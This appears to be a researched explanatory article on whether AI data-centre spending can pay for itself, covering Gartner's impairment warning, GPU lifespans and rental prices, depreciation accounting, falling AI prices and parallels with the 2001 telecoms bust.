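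The models still can't do a lot of work reliably. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test of six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Customers already spend heavily on models that fall short of that standard, and may spend much more on models that meet it. The most optimistic revenue forecasts depend on that increase coming while today's servers are still running.

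### What Gartner's $3.5 trillion refers to

The research firm Gartner is much more pessimistic. On 14 October 2026, it warned that if companies keep spending at their current pace, over $3.5 trillion of their investment in AI infrastructure "could be exposed to impairment" by the end of 2030, meaning they might have to write down its value (Gartner, 2026).

Gartner's figure is close to Bloomberg's $3.2 trillion, but it is an amount at risk rather than a forecast of losses, and it covers worldwide spending on AI infrastructure, most of which has not happened yet. Bloomberg's figure covers only contracts that five companies have already signed.

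Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, gives the main steps behind the warning:

1. Gartner expects companies to spend $7.5 trillion on AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2030.
2. To cover that spending and its financing costs and earn a 12% return, data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030.
3. Gartner expects them to receive no more than $3.6 trillion, because much of what customers pay for AI goes to companies that own few data centres.
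4. That leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion.

The $3.5 trillion is smaller than the gap because a revenue shortfall differs from a fall in asset values. Gartner estimates that more than $4 trillion will be at risk by 2032, and it does not expect the 12% return before the end of that year.

The $8.5 trillion figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It is larger than six years of capital spending, which suggests that Gartner requires revenue up to 2030 to cover the full cost of everything bought by then. But a server bought in 2030 could remain in use until 2036, and a building until the 2050s.

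The result changes greatly if each asset has its whole life to earn back its cost. Suppose spending rises steadily from $0.5 trillion in 2025 to $1.8 trillion in 2030, which fits Gartner's totals. The table keeps Gartner's 12% return but uses the 60/40 split, asset lives and running costs from the earlier illustration.

| How owners recover the cost | Revenue needed by end of 2030 | Gartner's forecast | Gap |
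|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner's calculation | $8.5 trillion | $3.6 trillion | $4.9 trillion |
| Over each asset's life, with six-year servers | about $4.0 trillion | $3.6 trillion | about $0.4 trillion |
| Over each asset's life, with three-year servers | about $5.0 trillion | $3.6 trillion | about $1.4 trillion |

On this rough estimate, Gartner's revenue forecast would cover about 90% of what servers with a six-year life need to earn by 2030. The gap could be wider, since $3.6 trillion is the most Gartner expects and cloud companies also have to pay for sales staff and research.

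Revenue would then have to keep growing, because the equipment in place at the end of 2030 would need to earn about $1.65 trillion a year. Gartner expects AI revenue to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, with no more than 30% going to infrastructure. If the $4.4 trillion is a yearly figure, the only reading that fits the $3.6 trillion total, infrastructure owners would receive at most about $1.3 trillion that year.

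A disappointing return would not necessarily lead to write-downs. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) explains that the US test for write-downs adds up the cash that equipment should bring in without discounting it for time. If a $100 million group of servers brings in $19 million a year after running costs for six years, the total is $114 million. That exceeds the purchase price, so the company records no impairment when it buys the servers, even though its return is only about 4%. Much of a bad investment could therefore show up as years of low profits rather than one large loss.

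Gartner expects some companies to suffer more than others. It predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030 (Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*). Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet can pay for a poor investment out of their other businesses. The warning depends on spending continuing at its current pace. Companies could order less if revenue fell short, though Alphabet's existing contracts would limit how much it could cut.

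### How long do chips stay useful?

The investor Michael Burry, who bet against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, thinks the big technology companies overestimate how long their chips will last. He estimates that this will lead them to understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. In the $1 trillion illustration, cutting the servers' life from six years to three would raise their annual depreciation from $100 billion to $200 billion.

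Cooper thinks the companies' estimates of how long their equipment will last are reasonable. Two companies can plan to use the same machine for different lengths of time, so different estimates are not evidence that either is manipulating its profits. A company whose estimates are too long also has to record the remaining expense eventually. Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges when it decided to retire some equipment early.

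Chips rarely wear out within six years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from a US research computing centre that ran 448 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 895 days and 608 of the newer H100s for 146 days. The centre had to replace six chips in total. Google kept its last P100 chips running until September 2026, nine years after it began offering them to customers.

How much customers will pay for an old chip matters more than whether it still works. The table shows rental prices over time for the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Most figures come from Zeoli. The highest September rate comes from 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean report on data from the trading platform Ornn. The October rates come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

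| Date | Type of price | H100 rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Market rate | over $8.00 |
| Mid-2024 | Spot (no long contract) | $4.77 |
| Early 2025 | Spot | $3.60 |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 |
| 7 September 2026 | Ornn's cloud rate | $3.28 |
| 14 September 2026 | Spot index | $2.75 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Neocloud transactions | $2.74 |
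| Mid-October 2026 | Median advertised price | $3.53 |

These prices come from different kinds of deals, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, rents clearly fell by more than half in the chip's first two years on the market, and the price of a one-year contract then rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. By September, a four-year-old design rented for about half as much as Nvidia's newer B200.

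Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an Nvidia A100 GPU in 2020, and it now rents for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Running it costs only about $0.40 an hour, so its owner still has good reason to keep it on. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the neocloud CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029.

This evidence suggests that a three-year life is too pessimistic, but also that a chip does not earn the same amount every year. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought for $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network, earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second. By these figures, the buyer recovered the purchase price with a 10% return in less than two years.

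A later buyer would do much worse at the same price. If a $40,000 chip started at the March contract rate of $2.35 an hour and its rent fell 18% a year, it would earn about $41,000 over six years, barely more than it cost. The newest chips rent for much more, but the example shows that a chip can run for six years and still be a poor investment.

If the 18% decline applies to all the servers in the $1 trillion illustration, they must bring in more income at the start. The last column shows the operating profit the company would have to report in its first year if it depreciated the servers over six years in its accounts.

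| What happens to the servers | Income needed in first year, before power and staff | Reported profit needed, as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Six years, steady income | $182 billion | 7% |
| Six years, income falling 18% a year | $247 billion | 13% |
| Three years, steady income | $285 billion | 17% |

Amazon's 12% is just below the 13% it would need if rents fell as the A100's did. Google's 19% passes even the three-year test. But Google Cloud's profit also includes sales of chip systems, which may not continue at the same pace.

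Rapid growth also makes current profits look better than they will later. A chip earns the most in its first years, but a company charges the same depreciation for it every year. Most of the chips now installed are young, so depreciation takes a smaller share of their earnings than it will as they age. Zeoli calculates that depreciation would take 31% of the cash a fleet of chips earns if the fleet grew by 50% a year, but 40% if it stopped growing. A slowdown could therefore cut cloud profit margins by about ten percentage points even if no chips failed.

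Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied to Burry in November that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal accepts that old chips can go on working but argues that this doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment earns enough. Rents are better evidence of what a chip can earn, but the latest ones reflect a shortage. They could fall again when suppliers deliver the $1.9 trillion of equipment, power and other goods that the five companies have on order.

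### What do falling prices do to revenue?

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

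The price of a given level of AI performance falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year when models first reach it, slowing to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. The rate also varies by subject, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold a year at some levels of performance. Roodman and Bye caution that test scores are an imperfect guide to what customers pay.

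Revenue is price multiplied by use. If the price of the same work falls 13-fold in a year, customers must buy 13 times as much of it to keep revenue level. For revenue to grow by 40%, as Jassy expects at AWS, they would have to buy about 18 times as much.

Many customers move to newer, more expensive models or give models longer and harder tasks, rather than keep buying the same work. There is a hint of this in the Bedrock figures. Customers used 17 times as many tokens, so if total spending on the service grew sevenfold, as spending by the largest companies did, the average price of a token fell by about 60%. That 2.4-fold fall is far smaller than Epoch's 13-fold.

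For a data centre's owner, a chip's hourly rent matters more than the price of an answer. If better software lets a chip do 13 times as much work and the price of each piece of work falls to a thirteenth, the chip earns the same, as long as customers have enough work to fill it. Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. But rents for old chips still rose during 2026, so demand must so far have grown faster than supply.

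AI developers are more exposed to falling prices than data centre owners are. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Ornn argues that older chips can still run these models usefully, which would help the companies that own the chips. But customers who switch to an open model stop paying OpenAI or Anthropic, the data centres' largest tenants, which together account for about 40% of the cloud companies' order books. Losing that revenue could make it harder for the two to pay for the chips they use.

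### The telecoms bust of 2001

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for the internet. Many relied on a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T, found that it was doubling about once a year. At that rate, traffic would grow 16-fold in four years, rather than almost 25,000-fold.

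By common estimates at the time, companies were using less than 5% of the long-distance fibre they had laid in the US. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. In July 2002, the head of the US telecoms regulator, Michael Powell, told the Senate that the industry had lost about 500,000 jobs and $2 trillion of market value in two years.

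As in the telecoms boom, companies building AI infrastructure are ordering years ahead on forecasts of very fast growth, and some of their biggest customers depend on investors' money. New equipment worsened the telecoms glut by letting each fibre carry many more signals at once, and better software now similarly lets each chip do more work. These improvements make AI cheaper, but they would leave many chips idle if demand stopped growing.

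The biggest difference from the telecom boom is that customers are using what the companies have built. Most of the fibre laid then sat unused, but customers are still renting six-year-old chips and are paying more for four-year-old ones than they did a year ago. The main buyers are also far stronger financially. Global Crossing had never made a steady profit, while Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.8 billion in a single quarter.

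An AI bust would be worse in one respect, because chips lose their value whether or not anyone uses them. Fibre lasts for decades, so later owners could buy it cheaply and wait for traffic to catch up, which it eventually did. If the $1 trillion of AI infrastructure in the illustration stood idle for six years, the $600 billion of servers would be worth almost nothing. The buildings would still have a book value of about $300 billion, but a new owner would have to buy new computers before the buildings could earn anything.
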